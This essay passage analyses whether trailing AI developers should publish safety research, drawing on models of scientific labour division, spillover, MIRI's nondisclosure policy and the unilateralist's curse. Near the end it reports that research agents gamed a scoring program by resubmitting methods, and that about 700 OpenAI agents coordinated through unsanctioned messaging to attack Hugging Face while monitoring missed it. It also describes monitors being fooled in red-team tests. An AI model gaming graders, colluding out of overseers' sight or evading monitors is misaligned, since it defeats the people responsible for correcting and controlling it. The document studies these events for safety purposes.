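With 100 researchers, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05, the formula assigns 55 to the better method and 45 to the worse one, and they would succeed 74% of the time. If all 100 worked on the better method, they would succeed only 50% of the time, because the last people to join a crowded method add almost nothing.

Kitcher also shows that selfish scientists may divide themselves between methods quite well. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Some researchers will then leave the crowded method for one with fewer competitors. In the example, they stop moving when 66 are using the better method, and the community succeeds 73% of the time, almost as often as under the ideal division.

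This can fail if a method needs a critical mass of people, because a researcher who switches to it alone makes no progress. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. AI companies have managers who can do this, so a trailing developer could start serious work on a neglected method even if no individual researcher could.

Companies that keep their work secret, however, have little reason to try the worse method. Suppose the 100 researchers are split equally among ten companies. With only its own ten researchers, a company has a 20% chance of success using the better method and a 12% chance using the worse one, so all ten choose the better method. If they all publish and nine use the better method, the tenth would raise the overall chance of success by 0.2 percentage points by joining them and by 12 points by trying the other method. A trailing developer that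 mainly wants the winner to have a solution should then choose the neglected method.

Scientists' prize is usually credit for being first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this reward system divides up research especially efficiently when any success after the first adds little benefit to society. Finding a molecule's structure is one example, since finding it again adds little.

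In safety research, a second solution to a problem is often useful even after the first exists. Suppose the leading developer has a monitor that misses 10% of dangerous actions, and another team invents a different monitor that also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, 5.3% get past both. The second monitor is valuable in either case, but credit for being first gives researchers too little reason to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) mentions other problems with credit, which can reward well-connected scientists instead of those who were first, or lower the quality of research.

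### When fast sharing spreads a mistake

Publishing results quickly can make researchers give up on a good method too early. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with a familiar one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and only the two who favour it test it. The new treatment is better, but each of them gets a misleading result that is 60% likely if the treatment is worse and 40% likely if it is better.

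Once all four researchers have shared their results, even the most optimistic puts the chance at 46%, so nobody tests the treatment again and nobody finds the mistake. With these numbers, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's result, she would have put the chance at about 56% and run another test.

Similarly, an influential 1954 study persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they blamed ulcers on acid until Warren and Marshall's work in the 1980s revived the bacterial explanation.

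Zollman also ran computer simulations of small groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Researchers arranged in a circle, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer.

The result depends on researchers testing only the option they currently think best, and learning nothing about the new option from work with the old one. Safety research only partly meets these conditions. A company that abandons interpretability for behavioural tests will learn little more about interpretability, but a company that tries both on each new model can discover that it preferred the wrong one.

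Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of numbers in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). In the original, the old option succeeds 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. With groups of ten and 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%.

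The circle's advantage in accuracy also shrank when groups were larger or each round produced more data. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the circle was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 20 for the connected group. In a related model where researchers often try the option they think is worse, full communication gave better results than the circle.

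Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limited communication helps only when good evidence is scarce. It may be scarce in AI safety, since few teams study any one method and experiments on the largest models are expensive. But a trailing developer is also short of time, and a correct conclusion won't help the winner if it arrives after the winner has built its system.

There are better ways to prevent early mistakes than hiding results. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having some researchers continue with unpopular options and requiring more data before anyone abandons a theory. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) also finds that researchers with extreme initial beliefs can keep a good option alive, but that they never agree if they also have limited information. A safety team should therefore be stubborn enough to repeat a disappointing experiment, but still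 read what other teams have found. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* treats habit, imperfect communication and sparse social networks as different ways to keep a group considering several solutions for a while before it agrees on one.

Teams can also share their results at intervals. *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, by the psychologist Tom Stafford, describes an experiment in which groups solved problems over several rounds. People who saw each other's answers all the time explored too few possibilities. Those who saw them only every third round explored more on their own and could still copy good answers. Similarly, four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project separately produced images of a black hole before comparing them.

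Safety researchers could agree to test a method separately for a month and then publish their results on the same day, including failures. If one team finished early with a method that clearly worked, it should publish right away.

A leader that reads the trailing developers' papers but keeps its own work secret is less of a problem than it seems. In a later version of the model, a small group that sees everyone's results but shares none of its own tends to find the better option more often than the researchers who share. This is unfair to those who share, but a trailing developer publishes so that the eventual winner will be well informed.

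### Duplication, small teams and false claims

Secret projects often repeat each other's failures. Suppose only one of 20 possible methods works, and a team needs a month to test each. On average, a team working alone takes 10.5 months to find the right one, while ten teams that divide up the list and publish their failures take 1.5 months. When MIRI stopped sharing much of its work, a student planning a dissertation on related problems said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights.

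Some duplication is useful, though. If only one method works and a test wrongly rejects it 20% of the time, everyone who trusts the published failure will lose that method 20% of the time. Having a second team test each method independently cuts this to 4% but doubles the work.

Dividing researchers among more projects also makes each project smaller. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people work on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. They are spread across 70 organisations, an average of under nine per organisation, although the largest companies have far more.

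Small teams are a serious disadvantage if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher's formula for this case gives a team with a quarter of the people it needs only about 16% of its full chance of success. Suppose a full team of 20 has a 40% chance. Four independent teams of five would each have a chance of about 6%, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 23%. Those 20 people would have a better chance as one team, even though four teams would be more varied.

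Every extra project also produces more claims for the leader to check. Suppose that one in five failed projects wrongly announces a success. With ten projects that each have a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65%, and 36% of the announced solutions are genuine. With 100 projects that each have a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success is almost the same (63%), but fewer than 5% of the announced solutions are genuine. Suppose the leader also has a quick test that passes 90% of the genuine solutions and 20% of the false ones. Among the solutions that pass, 71% are genuine with ten projects but only 19% with 100, so a busy leader might reasonably ignore them all.

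Researchers could make this easier by reporting how their methods perform under the worst conditions they can devise. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) estimated, from a pilot study of ten papers, that at most 27.8% of alignment papers include such tests. This evidence is weak because one person classified only ten papers. But if such tests really are rare, many teams could approve methods that all fail in the same unusual circumstances.

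A trailing developer without a new method could still help by testing other people's methods on its models and publishing which ones fail. The leader would then have fewer false claims to examine.

### One Western AGI project or several?

Some people want Western countries to combine their leading AI efforts into one project that would do all the initial training of the most powerful models. In an online discussion of this idea, a supporter of separate projects argued that one responsible company could improve the outcome for everyone. It could share a solution to alignment, produce convincing evidence that standard training makes AI seek power, or show that a company can develop AI carefully and still compete.

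A critic replied that sharing a solution would mean giving intellectual property to competitors. The critic said companies had shared plenty of safety research, but mostly research they couldn't apply directly to their products. But the critic also gave a shared solution a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for convincing evidence and 20% for better practices. The two disagreed mainly about whether companies would share a solution, and much less about whether sharing it would help.

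The supporter also preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40% chance of solving it. But if the five are equally likely to win and share nothing, the winner has a solution 40% of the time, the same as the single project. If the two successful projects publish and the others can use their work, the winner always has a solution. The supporter's other reason was that a company with a safe and powerful AI could use it to check whether other companies' systems were safe, which might help even if the company kept its method secret.

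A combined project could keep much of the variety. Ten independent safety teams inside one organisation would have the same 65% chance of finding a solution as ten companies that publish, and they wouldn't have to give anything to a competitor. But they would share a budget, software and senior managers, who might move everyone to the method they considered most promising. Separate companies are less likely to end up using the same method in this way, but Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The supporter of separate projects later became more worried about racing and thought that two projects were probably better than one or six.

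Universities, non-profits and government institutes can test safety methods without building a competing AI, so having many safety projects does not require many companies racing to build the decisive system. A combined project could pay some of these institutions to pursue approaches its own managers had rejected, and let them publish the results.

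## What published safety research can give away

A published safety paper reaches the leading developer, but also the publisher's other rivals, criminals, and people who will trust its conclusions too much. Some of these readers could make the winner's system more dangerous, which would hurt a trailing developer even if it had no chance of winning.

### Who could misuse a safety paper

Safety research can also help make AI more powerful. This *capability spillover* usually comes from a training technique or an explanation of why models behave as they do. For example, a method for finding why a model makes false statements might also help engineers find and fix the cause of its failures at mathematics. The leading developer may gain little, because it probably knows similar techniques already. Other trailing developers would gain more and get closer to the leader.

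That would make it harder for the leader to be cautious. In Bostrom's examples, a finished AI needs another six months of work on its controls, or a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a large lead could accept either handicap.

Spillover can also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. If a paper speeds up every developer equally, nobody's chance of winning changes, so there is no competitive loss under the publication rule, but everyone has less time to prepare. Suppose the leader's safety level rises by one percentage point with each month of preparation, and a published method adds five points. If publication also brings the decisive system forward by three months, the leader ends up two points safer than without the method, but if it brings the system forward by eight months, the leader ends up three points less safe.

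Details of a safeguard can help attackers. Someone who wants to get past a filter on a commercial chatbot normally has to test attacks on the live product, where the company may notice and close the account. If the company has published the filter itself, the attacker can test thousands of attacks privately and use only the one that works. The attacker could also be an AI model. Models are trained on text from the internet, so a model might learn from a published paper how its developer plans to monitor it.

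The fourth danger is *false confidence*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader's system has a fatal fault, and the leader plans a slow review that would find the fault half the time. The risk of disaster is then 10%. Another company publishes a quick test and claims it finds 70% of such faults, so the leader uses the test instead of the review. The risk falls to 6% if the claim is true, but rises to 14% if the test finds only 30%, even though both companies were trying to make the system safer.

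Publication is also one of the best ways to find such mistakes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences against images altered to fool AI systems, all from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partially. An attacker could have used the same papers, but if the defences had not been published, their inventors might have gone on trusting methods that didn't work.

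### An early argument about decision theory

The worry about spillover is older than the current race. In online discussions in 2012 and 2013, an independent researcher who had worked on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, warned MIRI that such research might shorten the time until advanced AI. He also worried about research on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Progress on either could help people build an unsafe AI as much as a safe one.

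MIRI might have tried to publish only on harmless problems, but the critic doubted that researchers would stick to them. To give an AI human preferences, they would have to understand what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty. Some would also want to publish whatever they found to build their academic reputations. He admitted that he had trouble stopping himself. Even after mostly giving up decision theory, he planned to attend a MIRI workshop because he was curious where the subject was going.

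MIRI's director at the time agreed that these dangers were real, but thought open work also had benefits. Another participant argued that an open project would develop the theory faster but would clearly be a bad idea near the end, so it should stop being open at some point. The participant thought that point had not arrived, because there was hardly any theory yet. They guessed that the chance of never solving the problem was about 95% if people worked on it then and 97% if they waited for better tools, such as computer emulations of human brains. On these guesses, early work raised the chance of success from 3% to 5%, even if it also made a disaster in the near future more likely.

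The critic replied that researchers would have to stop encouraging open work well before the dangerous stage, because a large research community could not stop at short notice. Some outsiders would also use the results before the safety work was complete, for example because they cared only about the near future.

A senior MIRI researcher later conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI sooner. He still preferred 10 years of work ending in systems with well-understood foundations to 20 years ending in improvised fixes. He expected disaster by default, so he thought the research would mostly make disasters happen sooner, while creating a few successes that would not otherwise occur.

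The value of this trade depends on how likely disaster is without the research. Someone who thinks the world will probably manage anyway has much more to lose from having less time to prepare. There is little sign of the predicted spillover. Today's leading models came from scaling up deep learning, which drew very little on MIRI's work on decision theory or logical uncertainty.

### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure

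In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained why in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

Soares didn't know whether a successful theory of alignment would be more like interval arithmetic or more like probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single rounded value. This guarantees that rounding errors stay within known limits, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If alignment theory were like that, MIRI should distribute it as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. An alignment theory like that might lead to more powerful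 AI, and it could take five or ten years for anyone to see how.

Soares also gave a psychological reason for the policy. He said researchers were avoiding promising ideas because they had not yet worked out whether those ideas could help make AI more powerful. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea immediately and consider its dangers only if they wanted to release it. This evidence is based on the researchers' own impressions, and it supports keeping a project private at the start more than keeping it secret permanently.

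MIRI also thought outsiders would get little from its half-formed ideas, and that explaining them took time away from research. Soares compared the work to Faraday's journals on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell turned the physics into equations. He acknowledged the policy would make it harder to collaborate with the few outsiders working on the same problems.

Soares also noted that spillover is less of a danger if advanced AI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. He was too unsure about timelines to rely on this. But a trailing company that expects the race to end within two or three years has a good reason to publish abstract theory, because a spillover that takes ten years to appear would come too late to change who wins.

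AI may be shortening that delay. Willison (2026) posted a warning that in mathematics, even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-assisted effort to solve it first. If the same happens in AI research, a vague description of a promising direction could give away much more than it would have in 2018.

OpenAI cautiously welcomed the policy. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that it would at least produce data about the consequences of such a step. OpenAI also wrote in its charter that year that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

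MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that its policy of nondisclosure by default applied to its research overall. At the end of 2020, the institute announced that its leaders considered the research programme behind the policy largely a failure. By 2024 it had turned towards policy and public outreach. Readers of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change, though one wondered whether staff recruited for technical research could adapt. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

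MIRI's experience produced less data than Clark hoped. The research failed by its leaders' own standards, but it might have failed even if MIRI had published it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from AI companies, because they haven't seen what MIRI withheld.

### Training models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, is a much stronger case of capability spillover. Its safety purpose was to let people show an AI what they want when they can't write it as a precise formula.

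The training has three steps. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A separate *reward model* then learns to give each output a score, r, so that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Developers then train the main model to produce high-scoring outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

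Five years later, OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback over those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used a similar method, and Google announced a competing chatbot within ten weeks. The delay between the first paper and ChatGPT was about as long as Soares feared such delays might be.

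Critics of the method argue that it did more to speed up the race than to make AI safe. It turned awkward research models into products that millions of people wanted, and the resulting money and attention drew new competitors. It may also have created false confidence, since a model trained to give answers people like can seem more trustworthy than it is.

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, defended the research in 2023. He argued that it had only a small effect on timelines because companies could have made their models nearly as useful by simpler means, such as training them to imitate good answers. He also thought researchers had to get a simple form of human feedback working before they could study the harder problem of supervising an AI that does things people can't evaluate.

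Some evidence suggests that the method was replaceable. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a language model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any reinforcement learning. In 65% of comparisons, judges rated its answers as equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. But by then developers could see from ChatGPT what kind of product to aim for. The result makes it likely that some company would have built a popular chatbot without the 2017 paper, but it doesn't show how much later.

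The net effect is therefore still in dispute. A company deciding whether to publish a similar method today should ask how soon others would get the same commercial benefit without it. Withholding the method would protect very little if others would get that benefit within a few months anyway.

### Checking whether safety work is really capability work

Safety tests can make it hard to see what a piece of research has achieved. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave many language models a set of general capability tests and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked how closely this score tracked the models' results on safety tests.

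Some of the safety tests measured much the same thing as general capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with the capability score. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

A high correlation between capability and scores on a truthfulness test means that the leader's next model will probably do better on the test anyway. A method that raises the score may therefore add little to the leader's safety, in which case its δ in the publication rule would be close to zero. The correlation doesn't prove that work on truthfulness makes models more capable.

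The 2024 figures are about old models, and newer research suggests that at least one kind of safety does not come automatically with capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded, and the agents' resistance had little correlation with their size or capability. The leader can't assume its next model will be harder to hijack, so a trailing developer with a good defence has something useful to offer.

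Correlations between tests measure spillover only indirectly. Before publishing, a developer could measure it more directly by training two copies of a model, one with the new safety method and one without, and giving both the same capability tests. If the copy with the method is no better at programming or science, direct spillover is probably small. The experiment would not measure the effect of any ideas readers might later develop from the paper.

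### When openness is safest

Bostrom generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance, which can build trust. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also encourage racing. He approves of openness about safety methods if they don't give away too much else, but the method of training on human feedback arguably did.

Bostrom approves partly because people deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability. A team that overestimates its model's programming ability will find out when the programs don't run, but it may not discover that it has overestimated the model's safety until it is too late, so it needs outsiders to check. Bostrom also suggests that outsiders may be more willing to contribute to safety than to a company's competitive advantage, though he thinks this argument could reverse for an exceptionally altruistic team.

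If every company uses the same published safeguard, their systems may all share its flaws. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI systems built from a common template. A trailing developer can reduce this danger by publishing its tests as well as its safeguard, so that other teams can look for failures and build alternatives.

Bostrom suggests that a project might start out open about its science and code and become closed later. Information released long before the final stage will have spread by then anyway, so releasing it early gives away little. This works less well for safety methods, because a safeguard for the most advanced models may not be possible until late in the race, when the leader needs it most and any spillover would do the most harm. Sharing methods privately with the leader therefore becomes more attractive as the race goes on.

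### When the most optimistic developer decides

Several trailing developers may each be able to publish the same method, and it becomes public if even one of them does, whatever the others think. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show that this makes harmful releases more likely, because the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the benefit.

Suppose publishing a method would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer that has the method estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error (standard deviation 1) and publishes if its estimate is above zero.

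| Developers with the method | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

None of these developers is reckless, and each is right 84% of the time. If ten of them agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of publication would fall from 82% to about 0.2%.

They can also reduce the danger without talking to each other, by requiring stronger evidence before they publish. If each of the ten publishes only when its estimate is above 1.1, the chance that anyone publishes the harmful method is again 16%. A method with a true value of +1 would still almost certainly be published, since only one of the ten needs an estimate above 1.1.

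Real developers probably share some of their errors, because they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. Shared errors make the curse weaker than in the table, but they also make a vote less reliable. Developers' interests differ too. A company with almost no chance of winning has the least to lose from spillover, so it might publish even if it agrees with the others about the facts.

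The volunteer's dilemma leads to too little publication, because developers agree that publishing would help but each leaves it to another. The unilateralist's curse leads to too much, and it arises when developers disagree about whether publishing would help at all. A trailing developer should therefore be quick to publish a method that nearly everyone considers harmless, and slower if people it respects have specific objections.

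### Deciding what to release

A trailing developer can first ask whether the research would give the leader anything it wouldn't soon have anyway. If not, even a small danger is reason enough not to publish. If it would, the developer can train the two copies described above to check for spillover, and have a team of its own engineers use a draft of the paper to try to defeat the safeguard. It should also report the conditions under which the method failed, so that readers don't rely on the method too much. If the result is still unclear, the developer can ask several outside experts, including some who tend to oppose publication, and follow the majority.

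These checks lead to different decisions for different kinds of research:

| Research | Decision |
|---|---|
| A test for deception that doesn't improve the models it tests | Publish the test, but keep some of the questions private so that developers can't train models to pass them |
| A flaw in a safeguard that several companies use | Tell those companies privately, and publish once they have fixed it |
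| A training method that makes models safer but also much more capable | Share it privately with the likely winner, or publish it if rivals are about to discover it anyway |
| A theory whose uses are unclear | Delay publication, and set a date for deciding again |
| A collection of attacks that still work | Withhold the attacks, but publish how often they succeed |

Much research mixes these. A paper on a new monitoring system might contain a harmless general method, a list of the actions the monitor misses, and a training trick that improves the underlying model. The developer could publish the method, send the list to companies that use similar monitors, and leave out the trick if the monitor works without it.

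A publication delay needs a fixed end date, because withholding a paper takes no effort and nobody outside the company will complain. Its length should depend on the reason for it. A company waiting for rivals to fix a flaw might allow 90 days, a common limit in computer security. If it is unsure whether a theory has dangerous uses, it could ask a few researchers to spend a month looking for them, then decide whether to publish based on what they find.

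## Whether secret work inside one team is enough

A developer that withholds one risky paper might go on to conclude that it doesn't need outsiders at all, because its own staff can make its system safe and publishing is at best a favour to others. The problem for a trailing developer is that the system that matters will probably be somebody else's. But the leader may also believe that its own staff are enough, and if the leader were right, it would have little use for anything a trailing developer published.

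### What a team can do that outsiders can't

The people who train a model know which data went into it, how earlier versions misbehaved and what engineers changed afterwards. They can also test it at any point in its training. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final version, shortly before its public release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time.

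A team can also fit its safety work to its own system. Yudkowsky thought that safety had to shape a system's architecture from the beginning, and only the builders can do that. They can also act on a result right away, without first asking lawyers what they may disclose.

In an online discussion in the early 2010s, a supporter of MIRI's plan to build its own safe AI gave another reason to trust a small team. The team could choose members who knew the limits of their abilities, demanded very high standards of proof and would abandon any design they couldn't show to be safe. If such a team failed, it would probably build nothing, which is much better than building something dangerous.

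The newest argument for self-sufficiency is that AI can do the safety research. A company with the strongest model can set thousands of copies to work on safety before anyone outside has used it.

### Automated safety researchers

The best evidence for this argument comes from an Anthropic study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already had tests for, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open-weight model to misbehave less.

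The agents started from a survey of the published literature. Each then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from a separate program and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could read each other's results. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 50% of the gap to a perfect result on two tests but only 2% of the gap on a third would score 17%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

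For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered only seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each (not counting the chips they trained on), while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

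Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers each submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck. They add that researchers at the leading companies, given more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than the 28 they recruited.

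In another experiment, closer to what a secretive company would do, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic could have provided. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. A company could therefore do a lot of useful safety work without outside help, at least on problems it knows how to measure.

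But the agents had outside help, since most of their tests were public and they built on published methods. In one experiment, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap to perfect behaviour with the literature survey and 20.7% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference is suggestive at most. A team that used everyone's published research and published nothing would be free riding, and if every team did the same, the agents would have less and less new research to build on.

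The agents also explored a narrower range of methods than their number might suggest. On the problem of models agreeing too readily with users, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach. They could not work on problems that had no test, and new kinds of misbehaviour may appear first in the most advanced models. The monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

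Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) are more worried about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that much alignment research consists of judgements that people are bad at checking, such as whether good behaviour in a test implies good behaviour in the world. An AI that learns from human approval will make fewer of the mistakes reviewers notice, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

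Five reassuring internal studies may therefore all have missed the same problem, and a manager who treated them as independent would be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen but do not measure how often it does. Even so, a company that replaces human researchers with copies of its own model has particular reason to want somebody else to check the results.

### Five conditions for secrecy to be enough

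Secret work inside one team is enough only if all of the following are true:

- The team wins the race.
- Its approach to safety is correct.
- It notices the mistakes it makes in applying that approach.
- Its managers act on what it finds.
- No other developer's system can cause the disaster.

If a team keeps its safety work secret and loses the race, the outcome depends on the winner's system, which was built without that work. Even a perfect safety method, kept secret by a developer with a 5% chance of winning, would have only a 5% chance of mattering.

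A team's approach to safety can be wrong even if the team carries it out flawlessly. For example, a company might train its system to follow instructions perfectly when the real danger is that one of its executives will instruct it to seize power.

A company may also fail to notice its own mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week after its agents first behaved problematically to realise that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. She also quotes Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, as saying that companies often run models internally before deploying safeguards, and that their published tests may not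 reflect how they use the models.

Managers may know about a fault and go ahead anyway, for example if a repair would take three months and a rival is two months behind. If only employees know about the fault, all they can do is object internally, resign or break confidentiality. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

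Finally, even if a team wins with a safe system, a careless rival might finish a month later and cause the disaster. The winner could perhaps use its own system to prevent this, but it would have to be able and willing to interfere with every other project in the world. Otherwise, those projects need safety methods too.

If each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. For a leader with a more realistic 60% chance of winning, that falls to 39%, and for a trailing developer with a 5% chance of winning, it falls to about 3%. Some of the remaining 97% of cases could still turn out well, since a rival could win safely without help. But that depends on work the trailing developer can influence only by letting other people use its research.

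### What happened to proofs in cryptography

A critic of MIRI's plan doubted that even a careful team would notice its mistakes. He feared the team would prove its design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that its formal definition of safety left something out. He said both happened often in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to do such proofs. Another participant thought he was protected because he could tell whether he understood something, but the cryptographers who published faulty proofs presumably thought they understood their proofs too.

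One example is OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting whether anyone has altered them. The American cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of its security, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker could forge messages that OCB2 would accept as genuine, and further work showed how to recover the contents of encrypted messages. The proof relied on a component that was secure only if the rest of the method followed certain restrictions. Rogaway, his reviewers and a standards committee had all missed that OCB2 did not always follow them.

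An AI company could easily make the same kind of mistake. It might show that a monitor works as long as the model can't read the monitor's code, then connect the model and the monitor to the same file system.

The example also shows that outside scrutiny can be slow. OCB2 was public for 14 years before anyone broke it, while the AI race may last only a few more years. Publishing a safety method lets other people look for its faults, but they still need a reason to look soon.

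The comparison with cryptography fails in several ways. Most AI safety work doesn't offer a proof, so we can't use the record of failed proofs to estimate how often it will turn out to be wrong. It may well be wrong more often. The critic thought researchers found it easier to prove an ordinary algorithm correct than a cipher secure, because they can test the algorithm and say exactly what "correct" means. He expected both to be even harder for AI than for ciphers.

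Anyone with a cipher's specification can try to break it, but a paper about a safeguard for an unreleased model is hard to check without the model. Cryptographers can also publish a design safely because a good cipher stays secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key. Many AI safeguards have no equivalent of a key, so an attacker who knows how a monitor works may know enough to avoid it.

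Users can replace a cipher that fails, and the attack on OCB2 did not affect its successor. But a developer can't count on a second attempt after its AI causes a catastrophe. It is therefore more important that outsiders check the work beforehand, which they can do without publishing every detail.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine its internal records. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents, which should not have been able to communicate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

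For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records of individual agents, selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After the investigators pointed out in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records from a broader search, including some they already had. To check whether these were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An internal team could have done all this too, but the people who chose the first records might not have realized that their selection was too narrow.

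OpenAI could still remove any non-public information from the published version, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had over 100. METR said that, apart from redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model involved. They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, so their findings give no assurance that a similar attack won't happen again.

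The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents they were investigating, and it made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. METR also admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

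A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing safeguards with access to internal systems. Acting as a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled some of the company's monitors, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Anthropic could learn where its monitoring was weak without giving attackers a guide to avoiding it.

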